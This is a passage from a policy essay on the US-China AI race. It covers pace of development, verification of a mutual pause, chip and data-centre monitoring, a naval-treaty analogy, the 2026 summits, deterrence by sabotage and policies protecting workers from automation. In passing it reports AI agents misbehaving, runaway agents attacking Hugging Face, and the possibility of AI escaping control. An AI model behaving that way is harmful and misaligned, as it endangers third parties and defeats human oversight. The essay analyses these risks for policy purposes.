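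Several Chinese experts made more specific objections. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said it was contradictory to ask for China's eventual cooperation while restricting its access to chips and openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would really slow down, since "they all want others to slow down while they keep running". In his view, both the call for a slowdown and the official refusal serve to keep China behind.

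Xiang's objection is fair, because Amodei does want a longer lead, and his company, Anthropic, has written about securing a lead of up to two years. Ma's prediction looks weaker so far. Anthropic and OpenAI have both postponed work on their next models, though neither delay is long enough for an American company to lose its lead over Chinese companies.

Chip controls therefore have a drawback that the formula does not include. They let the United States slow down alone for longer, but they also make Chinese officials less willing to believe that a joint slowdown would be fair. A government that expects to need an agreement within two years might reasonably offer to relax some controls in exchange for it, while a government that expects no agreement has good reason to keep them.

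### Whether regulation slows innovation

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* challenges two assumptions behind the claim that regulating AI makes a country lose the race. One is that a lead lasts. The paper argues that any advantage from dropping safeguards would soon disappear, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The gap has been more durable when measured in time, with Chinese systems about seven months behind on average since 2023. American companies have kept their lead but not widened it, even under an administration that opposes most regulation.

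The other assumption is that rules hold innovation back. Most of the research on this question concerns environmental law. Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed rules can lead firms to innovate in ways that recover some or all of the cost of complying. In 2017 Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the evidence and concluded that environmental regulation generally has small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner technology.

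Other studies are less favourable. After the European Union's data protection law took effect in 2018, about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half, according to the economist Rebecca Janssen and her co-authors. In France, many labour rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. Philippe Aghion and his co-authors found fewer innovating firms just below that size and estimated that the rules reduce innovation across the economy by about 5%. But both sets of rules heavily affected small firms, which most proposals for frontier AI exempt.

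None of this research settles the case for pacing, because a pacing rule is meant to slow development, while a pollution limit slows it only as a side effect. The research is more relevant to requirements for audits, risk assessments and incident reports. If these requirements slowed a laboratory by 5%, an eight-month lead would last more than 13 years, even if the rival copied nothing. It is therefore implausible that ordinary safety rules would make China win, unless they slowed development far more than this.

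Rules could also drive development abroad. Companies can train models wherever there are chips and electricity, but Congress could apply its rules to American companies wherever they train, and to anyone who sells in the American market. Researchers may move more easily than data centres. Wang notes that many Chinese engineers work in the United States because of higher pay and better access to compute, and a severe cap on research compute would remove one of those reasons to stay. Engineers who went back to China would be unlikely to find more freedom there, since entrepreneurs have been wary since the government's crackdown on technology companies began in 2020.

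### Accidents and public backlash

A country can also lose its lead by going too fast. Parrack observes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and that the company has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace that avoided such setbacks might be only slightly slower overall.

Developing AI at four-fifths of full speed for 30 months loses six months of progress, as much as stopping completely for six months. On speed alone, pacing would therefore be worthwhile if it prevented one six-month shutdown every two and a half years. The interruptions at OpenAI have been shorter. Preventing a one-month pause would justify only five months at the slower pace, so the argument depends on preventing an accident much worse than any so far.

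Public anger could halt AI development for longer than a laboratory accident could. Wang cites a Stanford survey in which 84% of Chinese respondents are optimistic about AI, more than twice the American share, and advises Americans to settle their fears if they want to pull ahead. But voters who lose their jobs may be hard to reassure. They would most likely direct their anger at data centre construction, and stopping it would damage the advantage in compute that Parrack thinks allows a country to slow down and keep its lead. A government that wants to protect its lead therefore has a selfish reason to address job losses early, although such a backlash is still a forecast.

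### A lead in models and a lead in use

The country with the best models does not necessarily benefit most from them. The Cipher Brief points out that armed forces take years to absorb AI, so a lead of a few months gives little military advantage until they have done so. Industry faces a similar delay. A bank that needs two years to reorganise its work around AI gains little from getting a model six months before its Chinese competitor.

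China concentrates more on using AI, partly by choice and partly because it lacks chips. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this focus to both industry constraints and government policy. JPMorgan analysts quoted by Qi see the United States ahead in capability and China competing on cost, openness and distribution. Wang says Beijing has focused on AI in manufacturing, where a cheap model that is good enough may be worth more than the best one. But a shortage of compute limits use as well as research, and on Parrack's figures the United States could run about nine times as much AI as China.

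Rules on jobs affect a country's lead in using AI, while limits on research affect its lead in building models. An American politician who opposes an automation tax because China would then build better models is confusing the two. The stronger objection is that Chinese exporters would automate sooner and undercut American ones.

Money connects the two leads. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, largely because they expect customers to pay for AI. A tax that greatly reduced sales would eventually leave less money for chips and research, which would shorten the lead in models too. The size of this effect depends on how broad the tax is. A tax on replacing staff in hospitals and local government would affect a small part of the market, while a tax on every automated task in the economy could change what investors are willing to finance.

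## Agreements between rival states and how compliance is checked

A country that slows down alone can keep its lead only for a while, but if its rival slows down too, the gap can stay the same as long as both comply. Such an agreement needs a quantity to limit, a way to measure it, a response to cheating, and terms that each side prefers to racing. By December 2026 the presidents of the United States and China had discussed AI at three summits but had not agreed to limit how fast either country develops it.

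### How much checking a pause needs

In a prisoner's dilemma each side gains by cheating, so an agreement lasts only if checks remove that gain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much checking this takes. In its scenario, two countries stop making their models more capable but continue their safety research. One country is six months behind and gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's work. If the trailing country secretly broke the agreement, it would need 12 months to catch up, because copying a leader that has stopped yields less as the gap narrows.

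Gan gives each country 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances and its rival does not respond, and 0.6 if it waits while the rival advances. These values are illustrative. Without checks, both race and end up with 1.0. With checks, inspectors may discover a secret advance in time. The other country then restarts its own programme, which leaves the cheat with 1.0 instead of 3.2. If inspectors make discoveries at an average rate of *m* a month and the other country has *w* months to respond, the chance of a discovery in time is 1 − e^(−*mw*). Cheating stops paying when

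*m* ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / *w* = 0.383 / *w*

With a window of 12 months, the detection rate must be at least 0.032 a month, which gives a 32% chance of discovery. A state that cheats can then expect 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 = 2.5, the same as if it complied. Checks can therefore sustain an agreement even if they would probably miss a violation.

Each country must also gain at least as much from a mutual pause as it loses from the checks. Each gains 1.5 if both pause instead of racing, and would lose 27 from checks at a rate of one discovery a month, so neither would accept a rate above 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556 a month. At that rate, the window must be at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.9 months.

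The window shrinks during the pause because compute keeps growing. Gan assumes that it doubles every six months. A country that starts cheating after one year needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7. At some point the necessary checks cost more than the countries would pay:

| Terms of the pause | Months it can last |
|---|---|
| Basic example | 18.9 |
| Both also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
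| Checks cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Checks cost twice as much | Cannot start |

Plan A, a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, would have the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, which is longer than any of these terms would allow. Freezing the number of chips as well would remove the main reason the window shrinks, but companies that sell AI services would resist a freeze more than a pause in research.

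A 32% chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable, but a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. To cut that to 10%, inspectors would need a rate of 0.19 a month, more than three times the rate either country would accept. Gan's costs also leave out the secrets that inspectors might take home, and the model leaves out false alarms, which could restart the race.

How much a pause improves safety depends on what happens after it. In Gan's simulation, a two-year pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 7% if the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's AI. If each country's AI stays dangerous until that country has finished too, the same pause cuts the risk only to 79%.

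### Counting chips and data centres

Companies disagree about how to measure capability, so treaty proposals tend to limit compute. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime with thresholds for training compute, AI chips gathered at fewer sites, limits on research, and international verification.

Few factories can make advanced AI chips, and the most important are in Taiwan. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. Data centres are hard to hide because they need a large power supply and give off a lot of heat. A treaty might ban training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a run of that size would occupy 32,000 of them for three months. A country that had hidden 5,000 would need 19 months to finish the same run.

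Inspectors can therefore miss some chips without ruining the agreement, at least at first. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed to train an equally good model by two-thirds, the 5,000 hidden chips could train one in about six months. Inspectors would also miss chips that smugglers had moved before the count began, and they would need access to China's own chip factories.

Joint monitoring of data centres' fences and gates is the most mature kind of check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates it as highly feasible within two years. It has a precedent in the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, under which each side kept inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years.

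### Monitoring training runs

Counting chips does not show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. Power use, heat and network traffic give some clues. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, whereas chips that serve customers can work in smaller groups.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let its governing body restrict the connections between chips so that they could run existing services but not train a large model together. If the body still could not tell what some chips were doing, their owner would have to switch them off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off.

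Reinforcement learning is harder to spot because much of it consists of a model attempting tasks, which looks like ordinary use. A developer could also spread a training run over many small sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests an agreement might ban research on such decentralised methods because they would undermine the checks.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes security features inside chips, and separate devices attached to them, that could eventually confirm what a chip is doing while keeping the model confidential. Many of these tools do not exist yet, and nobody has tested them against a state determined to cheat, so a treaty signed in 2027 would have to rely on cruder evidence.

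### Inspectors and insiders

Inspectors can check a company's records against the chips on site, install cameras and question staff. They can do this only at sites they are allowed to enter, so an agreement also needs to give them the right to visit undeclared sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention has included such a right since 1997, but no member used it in the first 25 years, probably because a mistaken accusation would harm the country that made it.

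Governments also worry that inspectors will spy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends pointing cameras at the chips to show whether anyone removes, adds or alters them. Nuclear inspectors have worked for decades under restrictions meant to prevent spying, but inspecting a rival's frontier AI laboratory would be new. Embedding evaluators at American companies could provide some practice.

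Research on better algorithms may leave almost no physical trace, so reports by insiders matter most for detecting it. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. The treaty had no inspectors, and Western governments learned the programme's true size only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. A secret AI project would need many skilled people, any of whom might talk, but a state can choose loyal ones and threaten their families. Insiders can also lie, and a treaty cannot ensure that they report violations in time.

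The four methods together are more likely to expose a secret programme than any one of them alone. If each had a 10% chance of doing so within a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%, just above the 32% in Gan's example.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

The closest precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty, which five powers signed in February 1922 to end a race in battleships. It limited the total tonnage of each country's capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers:

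| Country | Limit in tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and the five countries largely stopped building them for ten years.

The main rivals preferred these terms to an arms race. Japan's navy took up about a third of the national budget, and the US Congress was reluctant to pay for more battleships. Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers read its telegrams and learned that it would settle for 60%. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, so Japan could defend itself with a smaller fleet.

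The treaty had no inspectors, but capital ships were easy to count without them because a battleship took about three years to build, in one of a few large shipyards that foreign naval attachés could watch. A ship's weight was harder to check, and some Italian cruisers exceeded their limit by more than a thousand tons.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and their guns to 8 inches, but it did not limit the number of cruisers. Navies soon began to build cruisers of exactly this size, and a conference in 1927 failed to stop them. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines in the London Naval Treaty of 1930.

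Many Japanese officers found the lower ratio humiliating. In November 1930 a nationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi, who had accepted the London treaty. Hamaguchi died the following year. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired two years later. In 1937 it began to build the Yamato, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the old limit allowed.

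### What AI has in common with battleships

Few countries can build frontier models, which are enormously expensive and require large sites that are easy to see. A cap on training compute would lead to evasion, as the cap on capital ships did when navies turned to cruisers. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, better algorithms and running many copies of permitted models.

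In other ways, AI is harder to limit than battleships were. A spy can copy a model's weights. Data centres also serve hospitals and banks, whereas battleships had no civilian use. And a better algorithm can make a data centre far more productive without any change visible from outside.

The biggest obstacle to a treaty limiting AI compute may be agreeing on the ratio between countries. The United States has an estimated seven to nine times as much compute as China, so a freeze at current levels would leave China with a far lower ratio than the 60% of American battleship tonnage that Japan resented under the Washington Naval Treaty. A more equal ratio would require the United States to give up its main advantage. The naval treaty also set the same maximum ship size for all five countries, and an AI treaty could similarly set one limit for every training run without restricting each country's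 total compute.

### Three summits in 2026

When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, they discussed working together on AI safety standards but signed nothing, and the US trade representative said that chip export controls had not come up (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In September, US and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI as part of trade talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

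Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two governments had agreed to hold another round of the dialogue in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. They did not agree on any binding limits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

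The two governments differed even on what to call the technology. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). But the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still calls it AI.

The two presidents also took different positions in public. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump wrote on 24 September that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) reports that Xi said the same day that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Xi's statement leaves more room for common rules than Trump's, though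 it commits China to very little and Beijing had just rejected American calls for a slowdown.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent said in a speech on 10 November he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Meanwhile, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls again, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent compute.

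Trump and Xi met for the third time on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of AI.

The most specific result was an agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions human control of AI but not military decisions. The promise, if China confirms it, will go further than the one Xi and President Biden made in 2024, which covered only nuclear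 weapons. Neither promise includes verification or slows AI development. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

An incident channel is useful even without limits. If runaway AI agents attacked a Chinese bank as they attacked Hugging Face, a quick message could keep Beijing from mistaking the attack for a deliberate American one. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. As a possible next step, *The Closing Window* suggests that governments tell each other where their major data centres are and what their unreleased models can do. Each would know more about how close the other was to a dangerous model, and both would get used to sharing facts that they would later have to verify under a treaty.

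### The Paris Call and the United Nations

Other governments have tried to make progress without the United States and China. On 21 September, leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

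The signatories of the Paris Declaration promised outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents, and ways to shut systems down. They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said the text is too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. The declaration, published by the Dutch government as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Without the US or Chinese government, the signatories can improve safety at the companies that signed, but they cannot slow the race between states.

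On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Four days earlier, Trump had said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States and China can each veto UN Security Council resolutions, so the Council could not enforce a framework against either of them.

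### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe how the threat of sabotage could restrain an AI race without a treaty. They argue that if one state came close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals could start with cyberattacks that quietly spoil a training run and, if those failed, bomb data centres. A state that expects this has little to gain from racing ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and recommend making it more stable, for example by building data centres away from cities.

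Sabotage could be a faster response to cheating than restarting a research programme, so it might work even when there is little time to respond. But critics doubt that it would deter as nuclear weapons do. AI improves gradually, so it is unclear when a rival should strike, whereas a nuclear launch is unmistakable. Sabotage may also only delay a rival's progress. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran's nuclear programme continued. A state that feared attack would have reason to hide its data centres, which would make verification harder. An attack on American or Chinese soil could also start a war between nuclear powers.

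The danger to civilians grows as more of the economy depends on AI. An attack meant to stop a training run could also shut down hospitals and banks, causing the kind of disorder that limits on the race should prevent. Deterrence also would not protect workers, because employers could keep automating as long as no state tried to move rapidly ahead of the others.

### Whether an agreement could cover jobs

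The 2026 agreements and the treaty proposals described here do not limit job losses from AI. The draft treaty on superintelligence would let existing services such as ChatGPT continue, so employers could keep replacing workers with them. The US–China dialogue covers AI's "risks and benefits", which could include employment, but officials have publicly described it in terms of incidents, testing and human control.

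States have cooperated out of fear of unrest before. In 1919, two years after the Russian Revolution, the Paris peace conference founded the International Labour Organization. Its constitution warns that bad working conditions can cause "unrest so great that the peace and harmony of the world are imperilled". It also says that a country without humane conditions is an obstacle to others that want to improve theirs. Governments now create the same problem for each other when they loosen AI rules to compete. The organisation's first convention limited industrial work to eight hours a day, but neither Britain nor the United States ratified it.

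Fear of unrest has an advantage over fear of losing control of AI as a basis for agreements between rival states. Governments disagree about whether an AI could escape control, but they all understand the danger of riots. Unrest also hurts the country that automates, so that country has its own reason to comply.

Suppose that in Gan's example a country that advances also loses 0.3 through unrest at home. Cheating is then worth 2.9 and racing together 0.7, while pausing together is still worth 2.5. The shortest window at which the agreement works falls from 6.9 months to 3.0, a bigger improvement than halving the cost of checks would bring.

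Greater fear of unrest does not always help prevent cheating. If the harm from unrest is between 0.4 and 0.7, a country still gains by cheating, but a country that discovers its rival cheating would rather wait and get 0.6 than restart its own programme and face unrest, so the rival can cheat without fear of a response. Above 0.7, neither country wants to cheat. The calculation also assumes that a pause slows the use of AI as well as research.

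A limit on job displacement would be much harder to verify than a limit on AI training. Inspectors would need payroll records from millions of employers, and they would have to judge whether AI had caused each job loss. Governments may also refuse to share embarrassing figures. China stopped publishing its youth unemployment rate for several months in 2023 after it reached a record 21.3%. Rival states could start by exchanging research on which occupations are shrinking, which they could do without giving up any lead in AI.

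Unrest can also destroy an agreement that already exists. In Japan, economic depression and nationalist violence weakened the politicians who had accepted naval limits, and the officers who opposed the limits gained influence. The United States and China would therefore be more likely to reach a lasting agreement while unemployment is low, before people who have lost their jobs see restraint as a concession to a foreign rival.

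## Policies that protect workers while the race goes on

A government can protect workers without slowing its AI labs or waiting for a treaty. It can require employers to replace workers more slowly, make up part of workers' lost income, or give the public a share of the profits from AI. By December 2026, China had done more than the United States to slow the displacement of workers, at least on paper. American politicians were still debating how to measure that displacement.

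### Taxing automation for a limited time

The layoff-trap model supports an automation tax because firms that lay off workers ignore the sales other firms lose as a result. Two earlier models also support a tax, but for different reasons and at much lower rates.

Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, start from two problems that displaced workers face. Moving to another occupation takes time, and banks will not lend against wages that workers hope to earn later. Suppose that delaying a machine by a year would give a worker an extra 10 this year but cost them 11 next year, because the economy would be less productive. The firm uses an interest rate of 5%, at which 11 next year is worth about 10.5 today. This is more than the 10 gained, so the firm automates at once. But a worker with no savings, who would have to borrow at 30%, values the later loss at only about 8.5 and would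 prefer the delay.

Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to American wages since 1980. Without a tax, half of the eventual automation happens within 16 years. The best tax stretches this to 22 years. The tax starts at about 5% of investment in automation, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. It benefits workers in automated occupations as much as a 0.80% rise in consumption would, while other workers lose the equivalent of 0.19% and later generations 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%. A 2022 version of the paper put the gain at 4%, so the size of the benefit is less certain than the case for slowing automation.

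The result assumes that the government cannot give displaced workers enough money to tide them over. To help them as much as the tax does, it would have to pay the average displaced worker about $20,000, or about $30 billion for 1.5 million people.

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017, revised 2020) justifies a robot tax on grounds of inequality instead. In its model, people choose routine or non-routine work before they start their careers and can never switch. Robots replace routine workers and make non-routine workers more productive. The government can see what people earn but not which group they belong to, so if it gives generous support to everyone with a low income, some non-routine workers will cut their hours to qualify. A robot tax narrows the pay gap between the groups, which makes this less tempting and lets the government be more generous to routine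 workers.

In the model, the best tax on robots is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the one after that. It then drops to zero, because the workers who chose routine jobs before robots arrived have retired. The United States already taxed robots at an effective rate of about 1.8% after its 2017 tax reform, slightly below the model's rate for the decade from 2028. The model also implies that governments will struggle to phase out the tax as promised, because each new one would want to extend it to help the routine workers of its own time. Young people who expected this would have less reason to learn other skills.

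This second model fits generative AI badly. Generative AI can do much of the non-routine office work that is safe from automation in the model, so young people may not know which occupation to choose, and the case for ending the tax after three decades is weaker. Beraja and Zorzi's argument applies more easily, because a displaced accountant also needs time and money to change occupation.

Taxes this low might do little against a technology whose price is falling fast. If the cost of doing a job with AI halved every year, a 7% tax would keep the worker cheaper than the machine for about five more weeks. The tax of 27 in the layoff-trap example is much higher, at a third of what the AI costs. Neither model includes a foreign rival, so both leave out the main political objection to a high rate.

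South Korea came closest to such a tax in 2018, when it cut its tax credit for investment in automation by up to two percentage points. It still has more industrial robots per factory worker than any other country, though its companies might have bought even more without the change. The measure cost the treasury nothing because it only reduced a subsidy.

American tax law favors spending on AI over spending on training workers. Anthropic cites Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, who points out that a business can deduct the whole cost of an AI system at once, while an employer can give a worker only $5,250 a year in tax-free help with education. Congress could remove this bias without deciding whether automation is harmful. That would be a sensible first step, because it would give training and machines equal tax treatment without raising the price of AI above its actual cost.

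### Chinese rulings on dismissal

China's Labour Contract Law lets an employer end a contract if a "major change in the objective circumstances" has made it impossible to carry out. Employers lost two recent disputes in which they argued that AI was such a change.

In the earlier dispute, a worker named Liu had collected map data by hand for a technology company in Beijing. The company switched to automated collection in early 2024, closed his department and dismissed him at the end of the year. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reported the arbitration panel's reasoning in December 2025. The panel held that a major change has to be something the employer could neither foresee nor prevent, such as a natural disaster or a move forced by new legislation. It reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI to compete, and had shifted an ordinary business risk onto Liu by dismissing him.

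A court in Hangzhou followed similar reasoning in a case it published in April 2026. A quality supervisor named Zhou checked the output of language models for 25,000 yuan a month, about $3,640, until models took over the job. The company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him when he refused. According to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), the court found that AI was not a major change comparable to a merger or relocation, and that a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable offer. Michigan Public's *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* (2026) quotes the court as saying that the company's reasons did not include "negative circumstances such as business downsizing or operational difficulties".

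The rulings make replacing workers with AI more expensive but do not forbid it. Wang (2026) reports that the court ordered Zhou's employer to pay him more than 260,000 yuan, about ten months of his old salary. Spread over five years, that equals about 17% of his pay, more than either optimal-tax model recommends. An employer whose AI costs little would still recover the money within about a year.

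Employers also have lawful ways to cut staff. According to CBL Translations, if a major change really has occurred and talks about a new post fail, they can dismiss a worker with 30 days' notice or a month's pay, plus severance. It adds that courts have wide discretion over what counts as a major change. The same law allows mass layoffs because of major technological innovation, if the company has first tried to change the workers' contracts and has consulted them or their union. Chinese courts do not have to follow each other's decisions, although published "typical cases" guide them.

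Limits on dismissal also hurt people looking for work, because employers who expect trouble letting someone go will hesitate to hire. In the United States, the 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs seem to come from employers not hiring rather than from dismissals. A Chinese-style rule would not have helped the people who weren't hired, and might have left more people without work.

### China's employment policy for AI

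Chen Yixin left unemployment off his list of AI risks, but other parts of the Chinese government treat it as a matter of stability. The employment plan for 2026 to 2030 says employment affects the country's long-term order and makes avoiding large-scale unemployment a minimum requirement. According to The Next Web's *China's new five-year plan makes tracking AI's hit to jobs a national priority*, the plan also orders the state to track how AI creates and destroys jobs.

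On 23 October 2026 the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, added guidelines on AI. Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports 18 tasks in six areas, many of them about creating jobs. The official text, Opinion No. 29, also has more unusual passages on displacement, which direct authorities to promote AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and to control carefully how widely, intensively and fast labour-intensive industries adopt it. When officials review AI projects that need market-access approval and could cost many jobs, they must also assess the risk to employment. The text encourages companies to try out an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers in advance and help them into other posts.

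China's guidelines promise advice and training for people who lose their jobs anyway, and full, prompt payment of unemployment insurance to those who qualify, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). Only about a third of Chinese workers have this insurance, and many migrant workers lack it.

This is the closest any major government has come to managing how fast employers adopt AI. It resembles the gradual adoption that Acemoglu and Lensman recommend, starting where the harm is small. But much of the wording is weak, and the guidelines on displacement compete with the State Council's earlier AI Plus plan (2025). That plan sets numerical adoption targets with deadlines, while the guidelines set no limits. A mayor who has to satisfy both will probably put the adoption targets first.

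### Notice and reporting in the United States

American law mostly gives workers warning instead of protection from dismissal. The federal WARN Act of 1988 requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closure or mass layoff. New York and New Jersey require 90 days, and New Jersey also makes employers pay a week's severance for each year of service. The notice period costs an employer a few months' wages at most, too little to affect competition with China.

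The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2003 that employers gave notice of only about a third of the layoffs that appeared to require it. A company can also stay below the threshold, usually 50 job losses at one site, by cutting in small steps or not replacing people who leave.

In March 2025 New York added a box to its layoff notice form for employers to tick if automation contributed. By early 2026 no company that filed the form had ticked it. AI may have played little part in those layoffs, or the companies may not have wanted to admit that it did. Companies have the opposite incentive when they announce layoffs to investors, because a chief executive can present cuts attributed to AI as a sign of progress. These conflicting incentives are one reason counts of AI layoffs differ so much.

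In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had dismissed, hired, retrained or decided not to replace because of AI, and the Labor Department would publish the totals. The question about unfilled posts is the most useful part, since no existing notice covers them. But employers would still have to judge for themselves whether AI was the reason for each decision. Payroll records combined with data on AI use would be harder to distort. Anthropic (2026), in its *Economic Policy Framework*, supports requiring AI companies, including itself, to report on how customers use their models.

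### Replacing lost income

Unemployment insurance already exists, and governments can expand it quickly. Most American states pay it for up to 26 weeks and replace less than half of a typical wage, with a cap that affects well-paid office workers most. According to Anthropic's framework, extended benefits in the Great Recession and the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work, and household spending falls sharply when benefits run out. The main weakness is delivery, because many states' computer systems failed under the load during the pandemic. The insurance also pays nothing to graduates who have never had a job, the group for whom the evidence of harm from AI is strongest.

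Wage insurance temporarily replaces part of the pay people lose when they take a lower-paid job. An American programme for older workers displaced by trade covered half the gap, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who went from $48,000 to $40,000 received $4,000 a year. Anthropic cites research finding that the programme got people back to work sooner and paid for itself through lower benefit payments and higher tax receipts. Trials in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The American programme stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. Wage insurance also works only if there are lower-paid jobs to take.

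Politicians of both parties like retraining, but the results are modest. Anthropic's review of 56 randomised American studies found that an offer of training costs about $13,000 per person and raises employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by about $1,000 a year. The government recovers more than half the cost through taxes and lower benefit payments. Offering training to 1.5 million people would cost almost $20 billion up front, and only 30,000 to 45,000 more of them would have jobs. Programmes built around particular employers do better.

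Retraining may matter more if it moves people into better work instead of back into threatened occupations. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) presents a model in which the same amount of automation leads to much higher output and consumption when workers tend to move up to skilled jobs than when they tend to move down to less skilled ones. The trials give little reason to think that a short course can make workers more likely to move up.

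A universal basic income would reach everyone, including people who never found a job. It would also be far more expensive. Paying every American adult $12,000 a year would cost about $3.2 trillion, a tenth of national output, and most of the money would go to people who still had jobs.

Trials show that such payments reduce work only slightly. In an American experiment that Sam Altman helped to fund, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. Eva Vivalt and her co-authors found that the recipients worked a little over an hour less each week than a comparison group that received $50 a month. In 2017 and 2018, Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month without conditions. In the second year, they worked about six days more than other unemployed people. Both trials took place in economies with plenty of jobs, and the participants knew the money would stop, so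 neither can show how a country would change if millions of people lived on such payments permanently.

None of these payments makes AI more expensive for employers, so their direct effect on competitiveness is small. They may even improve it, since unrest has often followed cuts in support, and an angry public could block new data centres. The cost to the economy depends on the taxes that fund them.

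### Spreading ownership

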